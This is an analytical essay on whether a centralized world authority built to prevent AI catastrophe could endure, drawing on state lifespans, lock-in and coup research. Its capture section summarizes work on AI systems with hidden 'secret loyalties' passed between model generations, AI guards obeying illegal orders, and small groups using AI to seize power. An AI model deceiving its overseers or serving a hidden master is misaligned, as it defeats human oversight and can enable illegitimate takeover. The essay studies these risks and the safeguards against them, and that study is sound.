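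Scheffer suspects that older states recover more slowly from shocks. The Pueblo farmers of what is now the American Southwest went through crises around the years 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and each recovery was slower than the one before. Most pre-modern states left no such data, so the explanation is still tentative. In Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), Scheffer adds that a state's form of government made very little difference to its chances of survival. If so, a well-designed constitution may do little to make a world authority last, although the sample stops in 1800 and contains hardly any modern democracies.

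The studies disagree partly because they count deaths differently. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes the database from which Scheffer's team drew its 324 states. In it, a state ends when its form, function or sovereignty changes significantly, so Rome's change from a republic to an empire and changes of dynasty in China count as deaths. In Ciliberti's data, the Roman and Byzantine empires are one entity that lasted over a thousand years. Kemp also left out 30 societies because their dates were too uncertain or because they might not have been states, including Elam and Venice, two of the five longest-lived in Ciliberti's data. Leaving out long survivors makes old states look more likely to end than they were, though a few missing cases probably can't explain the whole rise in risk with age.

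Individual states may well become frailer with age even if the overall rate is flat. If each state's risk were constant but some states were more fragile than others, the overall rate would fall with age, as with the AI agents' tasks, because the fragile states would end first. None of these studies found a falling rate, and the simplest explanation is that ageing cancels out this effect.

Ciliberti's figure for the mean lifespan of old empires, 298 years, corresponds to a hazard of about 0.34% a year. Arbesman's figure, 220 years, corresponds to about 0.45%. The earlier example assumed 0.1%. If a securing actor failed at Ciliberti's rate and everything else stayed the same, the break-even horizon would rise from 140 years to about 650, or to about 3,200 if the calculation includes the danger that returns after a harmless failure. At Arbesman's rate, the exit would never break even.

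These rates could be too high or too low for a securing actor. Enforcement might continue undisturbed through a change of dynasty, as tax collection often did. But while an empire could survive a ten-year civil war, ten years without enforcement might be long enough for somebody to build a dangerous AI system.

### Rulers and their successors

Rulers last for much less time than states. Haywood's *Here today, gone tomorrow?* reports joint work which found that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of 10 years, or a hazard of about 7% a year. The pattern for Roman emperors was less regular. A statistical study by Joseph Saleh, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How long does a Roman emperor last for?* (2023), found that their risk of violent death was high in the first year of a reign and rose after the twelfth. Machines show the same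 pattern, because faulty parts fail early and worn ones fail late. A securing actor that had just taken power might also have a dangerous first year.

Chinese dynasties lasted up to about 300 years, so a regime can survive many changes of ruler, but a new ruler may want something different. The economist Bryan Caplan's chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), centres on this problem. In extracts published on Econlib (2005), Caplan observes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long and asks whether that was inevitable or just lucky. In both the Soviet Union and China, the party stayed in power after a leader's death but its policy changed. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began to open up the economy.

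Caplan concludes that a totalitarian state must solve the problem of succession to last. As long as freer countries exist, a state that shuts out foreign ideas to protect its future leaders from them falls dangerously far behind those countries. It therefore has to expose its future leaders to influences that may weaken their faith. A world government would have no such rivals, so Caplan sees great danger both in technology that helps to solve the succession problem and in political movement towards world government.

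Caplan also gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years *and* last for a thousand years or more. He admits that this involves guesswork, and repeats the figure on Econlib. Because the figure combines two probabilities, it doesn't show how durable he thinks such a government would be. It could reflect a 10% chance of one emerging and a 50% chance of it then lasting a thousand years, or a 50% chance of one emerging and a 10% chance of it lasting that long.

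The careers organisation 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1%. Its calculation gives a dictator only a 5% chance of ruling forever, even if the technology to do so exists and the dictator tries to use it. The figure is low partly because the rest of the world would resist. A securing actor would already have overcome that resistance or won the world's consent, so its chance of lasting could be much higher.

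### What brought regimes down, and what AI might change

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman think past instability is weak evidence that stability is impossible. In *AGI and Lock-in*, they list four things that have destabilized governments, without claiming the list is complete. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could remove each one.

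**Foreign intervention** can end a regime. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because Germany lost a war. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their local allies overthrew it. Foreigners can also disrupt a regime without invading. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns when an American fleet arrived in 1853, and the government then rearmed. Caplan thinks Soviet party members lost their faith in communism because they saw richer and happier societies abroad.

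A securing actor that dominated the whole world would have no foreigners to fear or envy. Finnveden and colleagues add that it could build enough loyal AI systems to far outnumber everyone else. It could then easily watch anyone who might build rival weapons.

But an empire can collapse without being conquered. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World* describes a computer simulation of farming societies in which growing neighbours annex about 70% of states. The other 30% collapse from internal pressures, including competition among a growing elite for a limited number of positions. The largest empires have few rivals strong enough to invade them, but they all eventually collapse from within and don't last correspondingly longer. Those pressures belong to agrarian societies and might not affect a government run by machines, but the model shows that removing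 foreign enemies does little to help an actor last if the other causes of collapse remain.

Ageing and death limit how long a dictator can rule, as they did with Stalin, but AI could remove that limit. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines that Stalin had been able to upload his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or to train an AI that closely imitated him. Copies of Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army, and without outside interference the regime could have lasted indefinitely. AI systems don't age, and someone who stores copies of one in many places can replace it after an accident or an assassination.

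It is unclear how much difference ending ageing would have made in the past. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that it would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Most dictators presumably lose power to other people long before they would die of old age, so a long-lived dictator would still need protection from coups. This doesn't refute Caplan's argument, which concerns regimes that outlast their founders and then change course.

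New technology can change which values prevail. When people took up farming, they began to live in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and they probably became more accepting of it. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues expect such upheavals to stop at technological maturity, when people have made every major invention, but they think a dominant power could be safe from them well before then. A new technology can help one set of values beat another when the two sides start out fairly equal, but it is unlikely to give a powerless faction enough of an advantage to defeat a coalition with any number of loyal AI workers.

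This deals with new values that win by force or faster growth, but does less about those that persuade the people in charge. Protestantism spread partly because princes converted, which no army could have prevented. An actor that wanted its values to stay fixed would need some way to stop its own decision-makers from changing their minds.

**Internal rebellion.** In 193 CE, the Praetorian Guard murdered the Roman emperor Pertinax, whom it was supposed to protect, and sold the throne to the highest bidder. A coup usually needs essential supporters, such as soldiers, to join it or at least stand aside. Finnveden and colleagues argue that if AI systems aligned with the government's goals did these supporters' work, rebels would have no one to win over. A rebellion might still succeed against a government whose supporters all stayed loyal, but only if the rebels were nearly as strong as the government,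 and a dominant actor could prevent that. The argument depends on the AI systems staying loyal, which is a separate question.

### Keeping a goal fixed

A securing actor that survived all four dangers could still gradually forget or reinterpret its purpose. Finnveden and colleagues describe several ways to prevent this.

Writing preserves only a small part of what the writer thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never imagined. An institution with AGI could preserve a whole mind, either by copying a human brain into software or by training an AI that had discussed the institution's goals at length with its founders. When a rule's meaning was unclear, officials could start up a fresh copy and ask it. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the American constitution.

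The stored mind also has to remain intact. The simplest kind of error correction keeps several copies of each piece of data and goes with the majority. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies has about a 0.03% chance of being wrong, and the majority of five about 0.001%. Modern error-correcting codes do the same job with far less extra storage. A computer can also protect its calculations by running each step several times on different hardware and passing on the most common answer. The extra hardware grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even an enormous calculation would be practical to protect.

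These methods assume the errors are independent, but a meteor that hits a data centre damages every copy in it at once. The institution would therefore also keep copies in distant places and replace any it lost. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy the information.

Values can drift even if the hardware is perfect, because error correction doesn't prevent changes that come from learning. An AI system has to learn new facts to be useful, and if its values are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, learning could shift them. The concepts it uses to describe its goal could also change meaning. After centuries of social change, an AI system told to preserve democracy might understand "democracy" quite differently from its makers.

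The institution would therefore give less power to systems that had been learning for a long time. It could frequently reset systems doing routine work to a tested state. In jobs that need a long memory, less experienced systems could supervise the more experienced ones and keep testing their loyalty. For an important decision, the institution could start many copies of the original system, give each a different summary of the evidence, let them argue and take a majority vote. As with stored data, a vote removes errors that differ between copies but not a flaw they all share.

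Some arguments might sway the copies differently depending on the order they heard them in, or lead informed copies to conclusions that the uninformed ones rejected. A cautious enough institution could keep its systems away from such arguments and choose an imperfect but safe option. At the extreme, it could ban philosophy, or stop technological progress so that the old rules always applied. Finnveden and colleagues don't recommend this, and they warn that resets and constant testing could seriously wrong AI systems whose interests matter morally. They discuss such methods partly because unscrupulous rulers might use them.

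### How confident should anyone be in this?

Finnveden and colleagues regard the arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption as solid, but they are less sure that people can align AI systems and keep them aligned. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

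They are especially confident that an institution could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by letting everything stagnate. Lasting trillions of years would require leaving the Earth before the sun makes it uninhabitable, and perhaps surviving an encounter with an alien civilization. Aliens aside, they think a trillion-year stable society is more likely than not to be possible, and that this should be given a probability of at least 20%.

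All of this assumes that people have built AGI and learned to align it well enough. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would need only a fairly easy version of alignment because, with no competitors, it could use AI of roughly human ability and slow, expensive methods. They expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world if people never manage even that. The argument about preventing disruption also assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. The durability argument therefore doesn't cover the entry risk or the risk of bad values, so creating a securing actor could be a mistake even if its d were almost zero.

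Finnveden and colleagues also describe what would be feasible, which may differ from what people would do. Someone might build a securing actor in a hurry and skip the redundant copies, or refuse for good reasons to give up the power to change its goals. The argument undermines premise 4 of the reply, that a securing actor's yearly chance of failure never falls below some fixed level, but it doesn't show that the chance will fall to zero.

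The durability argument still has a large effect on any estimate. Suppose someone thinks a securing actor is equally likely to use these methods and never decay, or to fail at the same rate as Ciliberti's empires. They should then give the actor about a 52% chance of still being in place after a thousand years. If they think the chance of the first outcome is only 20%, that figure falls to about 23%. Over very long periods, the chance that a securing actor lasts is roughly the chance that the durability argument is right about it.

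### Lock-in escape velocity

A securing actor wouldn't need all this technology on its first day. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can be fairly sure of keeping power for 10 years. During those years they develop ways to stay in power for another 20, and during those 20 they find ways to stay for 40 more. If they can keep this up, they have reached what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity" and can hold power indefinitely. They may therefore become impossible to remove before the technology for permanent control exists.

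MacAskill speculates that the American founders may have managed something similar. Their constitution has kept some liberal values, in modified form, alive and powerful for about 250 years. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds those values into institutions that AI enforces, they could last for an extremely long time. The example is striking, but it is subject to survivorship bias. Many other revolutionaries wrote constitutions meant to last, and most people have never heard of the ones that failed after a few years.

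Whether the process works depends on the chance of failure in each term. MacAskill doesn't specify this chance, requiring only that staying in power be "very likely". Suppose the terms last 10, 20, 40 years and so on, and each has a 10% chance of failure. The actor's chance of surviving ten terms, or about 10,000 years, is 0.9^10, or about 35%. After twenty terms it is 12%, and it keeps falling towards zero, so the actor could last far longer than any empire has but would almost certainly fail eventually.

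The yearly failure rate halves whenever the actor's age roughly doubles, so this is another hazard that falls only in proportion to 1/t, too slowly to keep the chance of survival from falling toward zero. To avoid this, the actor must make each new term safer than the last as well as longer. If the chance of failure also halves with each term, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance of survival levels off near 81%.

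In a third, intermediate case, the chance of failure in each term is 10% divided by the term's number, so it falls from 10% to 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on.

| Terms completed | Years | 10% risk in every term | 10% divided by the term number | Risk halves each term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 310 | 59% | 79% | 82% |
| 10 | about 10,000 | 35% | 74% | 81% |
| 20 | about 10 million | 12% | 69% | 81% |

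The actor in the middle case also fails eventually, but it has a 69% chance of lasting ten million years, so that failure would hardly matter to anyone choosing between the two arrangements now. A securing actor needs its risk to fall quickly over the first few terms, but for practical purposes it doesn't need true escape velocity.

However, halving the risk every term is extremely hard. By the tenth term, which lasts 5,120 years, the failure chance is about 0.02%, or roughly one in 26 million per year. No human institution has shown reliability close to that, and nobody could confirm it by observation. We would have to infer it from how the system works, using, for example, the error-correction arithmetic. The least certain part of that inference is whether AI systems would stay aligned.

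In the halving case, more than half of the total risk falls in the first ten years. During those years the actor has few of the stabilizing technologies and may have many enemies. A 10% risk over a decade is about 1% a year, roughly three times the average for Ciliberti's empires. If the first term carried a 40% risk and the later terms kept their original risks, survival would level off at about 54% instead of 81%. People who want a centralized exit should perhaps shift some of their concern from the next million years to the first ten.

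### What could still cause decay?

Even if the AI systems stay loyal, their goals stay fixed and nobody seizes control, the people in charge could lose interest in enforcement. It imposes burdens every year, including surveillance and bans on some research, and when it works there is nothing to see. After five centuries without a disaster, many people would probably conclude that the danger had passed, even though enforcement might be the only reason no disaster had happened.

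One research tradition tries to explain how governing classes lose their cohesion. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* summarizes its central theory, in which political instability comes from worsening living standards, competition among too many elites, and a state short of money. The theory also borrows the medieval historian Ibn Khaldun's term *asabiya* for the collective solidarity that helps empires rise and whose loss helps them fall. AI could make a society so rich that wages and state finances hardly mattered, but it wouldn't create more places at the top of a world government, so elites could still compete for them.

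Automated enforcement needs no solidarity among soldiers or officials, but somebody must still decide whether to keep it running. If living people can relax the rules, enforcement lasts only as long as they want it to. Locking the rules would prevent this kind of decay, but people could then no longer correct a mistake in them. MacAskill mentions a grimmer possibility, in which a regime designs its future citizens to always support it. Those citizens would never want to end the regime, so it wouldn't even need to watch them.

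The rules could also become obsolete, because new technology can produce the same danger in a form they don't cover. For example, a limit on the computing power used to train an AI system would become less effective as people found ways to get the same abilities from less computing. A rule against training dangerous AI might not cover software copied from a human brain. The founders' stored mind could reinterpret the rules each time, but the more the world had changed, the more that mind would have to learn before it could answer sensibly, and the learning could itself cause drift.

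Freezing technology would keep the old rules relevant, but in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model it would also preserve whatever dangers already existed. In the very long run, as Finnveden and colleagues point out, an institution that froze technology too early might be unable to leave the Earth before the planet's end. A securing actor would therefore probably have to let some technology advance and accept some risk that its rules would fall behind.

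The economist Robin Hanson argues that cultures used to stay healthy in much the same way as species do. There were many of them, they changed slowly, and wars, famines and competition eliminated the ones with harmful customs. He worries that as the world's cultures merge and those pressures weaken, a harmful change in norms can spread everywhere with little to reverse it. His main example is falling birth rates across most of the world. A securing actor that left the world with one dominant culture would make this problem worse, because there would be no healthier rival to replace it.

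MacAskill starts from the same lack of competition but concludes nearly the opposite. He argues that competition between countries and ideologies has driven much of the change in history, so a world without it should change less. A reader of Caplan's extracts on Econlib made the same point, citing ancient Egypt as a state that lasted a very long time under little outside pressure. In Arbesman's list, two of Egypt's kingdoms lasted about 500 years each, more than twice the average. That is some evidence that isolation helps a regime survive, but two kingdoms don't prove much, and the simulated empires that collapsed without serious rivals are evidence against it.

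Hanson and MacAskill may both be partly right, since they discuss different kinds of change. Rivals force a society to change, but they also punish it for changing badly. A society without rivals may have fewer sudden upheavals and more slow drift in whatever direction fashion or internal politics leads.

Hanson has also argued that a world government could, in effect, commit suicide. Someone whose mood changes every month must get through hundreds of months without a single suicidal one, and a world government whose politics keep shifting has a similar problem. A reader on Overcoming Bias asked what mechanism would let one person destroy the world in a second, noting that the nuclear button exists to deter rivals and that a world government would have no reason to build one. Another reader took "suicide" to include becoming too stable to grow, and thought that leaders might let this happen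 without noticing. The first reader's objection is a good answer to the fear of sudden destruction, but it doesn't address gradual decline.

The stored minds described in *AGI and Lock-in* would be a strong defence against cultural drift, because changes in the outside culture wouldn't affect a copy that nobody had switched on. The people living under its judgments would still change, though. After a few centuries, the public might find the founders' views as strange as a medieval bishop's seem today, and would want to overrule them. Cultural drift could weaken enforcement only if the public still had the power to do that.

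## Could a person or small group capture the securing actor?

Even if no outsider could defeat the securing actor, one person or a small group might take it over from within. Its inspectors and AI systems would keep inspecting and enforcing, but on behalf of whoever had taken control. States have faced this danger for as long as they have had armies. Central control would make a takeover more harmful, and advanced AI could remove much of what has limited the danger so far.

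### One institution, one prize

Nobody today could seize most of the world's power in a single move. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that no country accounts for more than about a quarter of world output, and no company for as much as 1%. Even someone who took over the United States government would still face other nuclear powers and most of the world's economy. But a person who took over a securing actor would have no comparable opponents, because the actor's job requires it to overpower anyone who might cause an AI catastrophe.

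Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has ten equal powers, each with a 1% chance per decade of being captured by a small group. In any decade there is almost a 10% chance that at least one is captured, but practically no chance that all ten are, as long as the captures are independent. If a single institution with the same 1% chance replaces them, captures become about ten times rarer, but each one gives the group control of the whole world. People might guard one institution better than ten, but it would also attract more attempts because the prize is much bigger.

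But the captures may not be independent. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a coup in the country that leads in AI could let the plotters go on to dominate everyone else. Ten governments that all bought their AI from one supplier might also all be captured through that supplier. So having many powers protects the world only while the others are strong enough to resist a captured one and different enough not to be captured the same way.

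*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* applies the term to cases where AI gives one actor or a small group enough power to severely disempower most people, in a way that becomes entrenched. A securing actor would have that much power by design. Whether it used that power to disempower people would depend on who gave the orders.

### The guardianship problem

A force strong enough to protect a regime is also strong enough to overthrow it. Political scientists call this the guardianship problem, and the Praetorian Guard's murder of the emperor Pertinax is an example. A ruler can keep the army weak, but then it may lose to a foreign enemy or a rebellion. Many rulers have instead divided their forces and set a palace guard or secret police to watch the regular army. This makes a coup harder to organise but can also make the forces less effective in war.

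A securing actor would have this problem in an extreme form. It couldn't keep its forces weak, because they would have to be able to beat any likely combination of opponents. And no outside power could rescue it from a coup. Gabon's president had such help in the 1960s, when about 150 soldiers overthrew him and France sent troops that put him back in office within days.

Guards usually stay loyal partly because a coup needs many people to agree. According to Davidson and colleagues, mature democracies rarely see even an attempted military coup, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Rulers also need many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can stall or talk to the press, and workers can strike. In 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal,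 and the attorney general and his deputy both resigned instead. A third official carried out the order, but the refusals caused a public uproar.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed people to take part in them. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care whether its citizens prospered. Davidson and colleagues compare this to the "resource curse", in which governments that get their money from natural resources become less accountable to their people.

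In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said that anyone who wants to launch a coup or invade a country now needs many willing people, which limits how extreme the project can be. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that need, so a small group with a large AI workforce could do things that most people would find abhorrent.

AI guards could also be *better* than human ones. Plotters can bribe a soldier, frighten him or convince him that everyone else has already joined. None of these tactics would work on an AI system that reliably refused illegal orders. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore predicts that loyal AI systems would leave rebels with nobody to win over. But the same argument applies whoever the systems are loyal to. Using AI guards makes a ruler less vulnerable to the guards themselves but much more vulnerable to whoever trains them.

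### What would let a small group take over?

*AI-Enabled Coups* considers AI systems that surpass top human experts at the skills most useful for seizing power, such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. It cites an estimate that the largest AI company will have computing power of about 10^23 operations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17, so if an AI worker needed about as much computation as a brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion AI workers day and night. Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make such systems dangerous if a few people controlled them.

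The AI could have *singular loyalty*, meaning it obeys one person or a small group whatever the law says. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, a military rushes to replace soldiers with robots during a confrontation with a rival. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. The head of state later gives an illegal order, and the robots carry it out.

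Better drafting may not fully solve this, because leaders have legitimate authority and it is hard to say in advance where it ends. A robot might have to decide what to do when a president and a court disagree about what the law requires. It might also know less about recent events than a human soldier, which would make it easier to fool. The drafting would be especially hard for a securing actor. If somebody is about to launch a dangerous AI system, someone must be able to order a fast and forceful response, and the same authority would be very useful in a coup.

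AI systems could also have *secret loyalties*, appearing to serve their institution while working for somebody else. According to the report, the person most likely to arrange this is an executive at a leading AI company who has already replaced human researchers with obedient AI systems. The executive tells those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, and each generation does the same to its successor until one of them is running the armed forces, without any other human needing to know.

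In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought this would be very difficult. Researchers had trained models to hide their intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to discover, and the work required too many people to stay secret. AI that automates AI research would remove the need for those people and could make the deception far more sophisticated. Detection would improve too, so it isn't clear whether the deception would be caught. In an experiment they cite, teams that could study a model's training data found the objective its makers had hidden in the model, while a team that could only question the model did not. An auditor without access to the training data, or with much weaker AI than the company being audited, might find nothing.

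A person or small group could capture a securing actor before it existed, through secret loyalties in the AI it would later use. A new world authority would probably get its AI from whoever led the field at the time, and would inherit any secret loyalties that AI already had. Even an excellent founding treaty might make no difference. In the earlier formula, this risk is part of b, the chance of bad values from the start, and later reliability would not make up for it.

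The last risk factor is *exclusive access*, where only a few people can use the most powerful AI. Rising costs could force most developers to stop competing, or a government could merge them into one project. A small lead could also grow very quickly. Davidson gives a 40% chance that the first four months after AI fully automates AI research will bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates. ChatGPT came out about three years after GPT-2, a much weaker language model, so a rival four months behind could be as far behind in ability as GPT-2 was behind ChatGPT.

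In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) noted in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another, but thinks the leading company could still gain unprecedented power, particularly if AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Access could also narrow within a company. Executives might restrict the best systems for security reasons, exempt themselves, and use AI to replace the staff who used to need access.

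Many versions of a centralized exit require exclusive access, because the securing actor prevents a catastrophe by keeping dangerous AI away from everyone but one authorised project. Exclusive access is a risk factor for capture that other arrangements try to avoid, though it could still arise under distributed management if something went wrong. A securing actor would start with this risk factor, but it could still limit how many of its own staff could use such systems alone.

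These risk factors also make each other worse. Openly loyal AI researchers could insert secret loyalties into later systems. Someone with sole access to a superhuman adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army, or which systems would obey an illegal order.

### How a takeover might happen

*AI-Enabled Coups* describes several ways to turn such an advantage into control of a country. Military AI systems might follow one person's orders because of a flawed chain of command, or they might be secretly loyal to someone outside it. A group far better at hacking than everyone else might seize some systems and disable others. A group that had automated both weapons research and manufacturing might secretly build its own force. This has never been possible before because building an army takes so many people and so much time.

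The plotters wouldn't need to control every robot. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Forces this small can win if the rest of the army stays out from fear, confusion or a belief that the coup has already succeeded. An AI adviser that most officers relied on could tell them all at the same time that resistance was hopeless.

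A securing actor would be well placed to stop outsiders from secretly building an army, because watching for such threats is close to its main job. But the insiders who run the surveillance could exempt themselves from it. Other routes to capture might be easier than in an ordinary country, because the enforcement systems would already be in place all over the world, and a flaw common to all of them would let an attacker take control of them all at once.

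AI could also help a sitting leader gradually dismantle the checks on their office. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could use all of these powers against opponents, and could put loyal AI systems in bodies meant to restrain leaders, such as electoral commissions.

A person or small group could take control without a visible coup. Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours a scenario in which the United States still holds elections, but biased AI systems run by large technology companies influence who gets nominated. A small group decides foreign policy and investment, and most people go along with it because they are getting richer. In another of Hadshar's examples, an executive whose company supplies the army with secretly loyal AI systems never seizes anything, but the systems ignore certain orders.

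A captured securing actor could therefore look much like an uncaptured one. It would still prevent AI catastrophes, because whoever captured it would have strong reason to keep rivals away from powerful AI. Someone who counted only AI catastrophes might conclude that the exit was still working.

### Safeguards, and the outsiders they need

Davidson and colleagues think precautions could make the risk of AI-enabled coups very low if people start on them early enough. Developers should train AI to obey the law and to refuse any request to insert secret loyalties. Governments should set up military command so that no single official can direct enough AI systems to stage a coup, and should buy those systems from several independent developers.

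Technical measures would back up these rules. Outside auditors would search models for hidden loyalties, with full access to the training data and preferably to the code. Several people would review each piece of code that a company uses to build a model. The company would store a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places, so that later tampering could be detected. These measures have to work even against the company's own senior executives, whom ordinary security procedures tend to trust.

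A powerful leader could still remove many of these protections, but the report gives some reasons to think they would help anyway. Other powerful people might resist their removal because they would lose out. Many people who would take power if it were easy wouldn't go to much trouble to create the opportunity. And as long as nobody knows who will get the chance to seize power, even ambitious leaders have a reason to support rules that would stop any of them from doing so.

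Most of these reasons weaken once a securing actor exists. Everyone then knows who is in charge, and few outsiders have the power to object. If one institution controls all advanced AI, it has no independent developers to buy from, and no outside auditor has AI good enough to check its systems. Davidson and colleagues raise both problems for a single national project, and advise governments not to centralise AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

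Supporters of a centralized exit think that exception applies. The forum post *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* mentions their argument that concentrating power may be the only way to prevent an AI takeover. If they are right, the safeguards have to work inside the institution, perhaps by dividing its authority. The best time to negotiate them would be before anyone knows who will run it.

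### How likely is capture?

Ordinary coups give a rough starting point. Davidson and colleagues cite a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. If the world averaged about 140 countries over that period, the rate was roughly 2.4% per country per year.

In the earlier example, the securing actor lowered the yearly hazard by 0.0015 compared with distributed management. If every capture were a catastrophe, an added capture rate of 0.15% a year would wipe out that advantage, and the exit would never break even. To break even at all, the securing actor would need a capture rate at least 16 times lower than that of the average country after 1950. Even a rate of 0.05% a year would move the break-even horizon from 140 years to about 211. The requirement is somewhat looser if some captors would not cause a catastrophe, but the outcome then depends heavily on what kind of person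 takes control.

Mature democracies may well meet that standard, since coups are so rare there. But much of that record depends on soldiers and officials refusing to cooperate, and this is the protection that AI is most likely to weaken. A securing actor with AI guards could be much safer or much less safe than a democracy, and we can't tell which from the history of coups.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an essay from Forethought's newsletter, gives a more direct estimate, a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. More than half of that probability comes from scenarios involving a head of government. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or the head of a democratic government joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes through company leaders add up to only about 8%, mostly because the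 company's own government could notice and intervene.

These figures assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. Someone who gave those assumptions a 70% and a 60% chance, for instance, would put the risk at just under 10%, plus any risk from cases where either assumption fails. The figures also rest largely on personal judgement. nonplus combines gut estimates with a simple model based on other gut estimates, and gives wide ranges.

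The 23% is closer to the risk of capture if nobody deliberately attempts a centralized exit than to the risk of choosing central control, because all the routes start from today's world, with its many countries and companies. It may therefore count against distributed management. Spread evenly over a hundred years, a 23% chance is about 0.26% a year, which is more than the total hazard of 0.2% that the earlier example gave a world of many actors. Most of the danger would probably come in a short period around the arrival of superintelligence, but it would still be a risk of distributed management.

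Measuring the extra risk of central control would require a second estimate, for a world that tries to set up a securing actor, and that estimate could be higher or lower than 23%. A treaty body that took charge of AI before any autocracy got ahead might block one of the two largest routes. A crash national project under a president and one favoured company would make the other route much easier. People who argue about whether "centralization" raises the risk of capture may have different institutions in mind.

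### Governments and companies in 2026

Events in 2026 tested, in a small way, the claim that governments can still overrule AI companies. On June 12, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, one of the leading developers, to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on July 1. An executive order that month had asked companies only for voluntary early access to their models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

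This fits the view that a company would struggle to get past its own government. But Anthropic complied, so the case doesn't show whether a government could overcome a company that used superhuman AI to resist. The people who built a model also still have it after it is withdrawn from customers, and they matter most if the fear is a coup.

Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the company had sought assurances that the military wouldn't use its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026)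 reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* calls this dispute a warning shot. Each side had a worry that also appears in *AI-Enabled Coups*. The government didn't want a supplier to have power over systems the military depended on, which is the danger behind secret loyalties. Anthropic wanted limits on what the government could do with its AI, and Davidson and colleagues recommend contract terms of that kind as a check on heads of state. So a safeguard against capture by a president can look to the president like a way for a company to capture the army. The designers of a securing actor would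 have to decide who could refuse its orders, and anyone given that power would also have some power to capture it.

The dispute shows little about how a world authority would behave, because an actor that could overpower everyone would obey a court only if it chose to. In this dispute, two courts reached different conclusions about related designations, and the case could continue because both sides still accepted that judges would settle it.

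Very few people control Anthropic itself. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the company's October filing to go public gives ordinary shareholders almost no control. A trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. They lose that control once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be changed by amendment.

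*Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) reports that investors still paid $81.3 billion for shares in November. At the end of the first day of trading, about 5,300 founders and employees together held stakes worth $433 billion, slightly more than the combined wealth of the poorest third of American households. Concentrated wealth and concentrated control are both worth watching, but most of these founders and employees gained a fortune without gaining control.

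The filing shows that a small group can openly and legally hold lasting control over a leading AI developer. That control is split between two bodies, and the government showed in June that it could override the company no matter who ran it. This evidence doesn't show how the arrangement would hold up if the company had a decisive lead over everyone else. Rules about who elects a board work because courts, banks and employees act on them. If the company no longer needed its employees and had nothing to fear from courts, the rules would bind its leaders only if its AI systems enforced them.

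## Could the AI systems that do the enforcing turn against their controllers?

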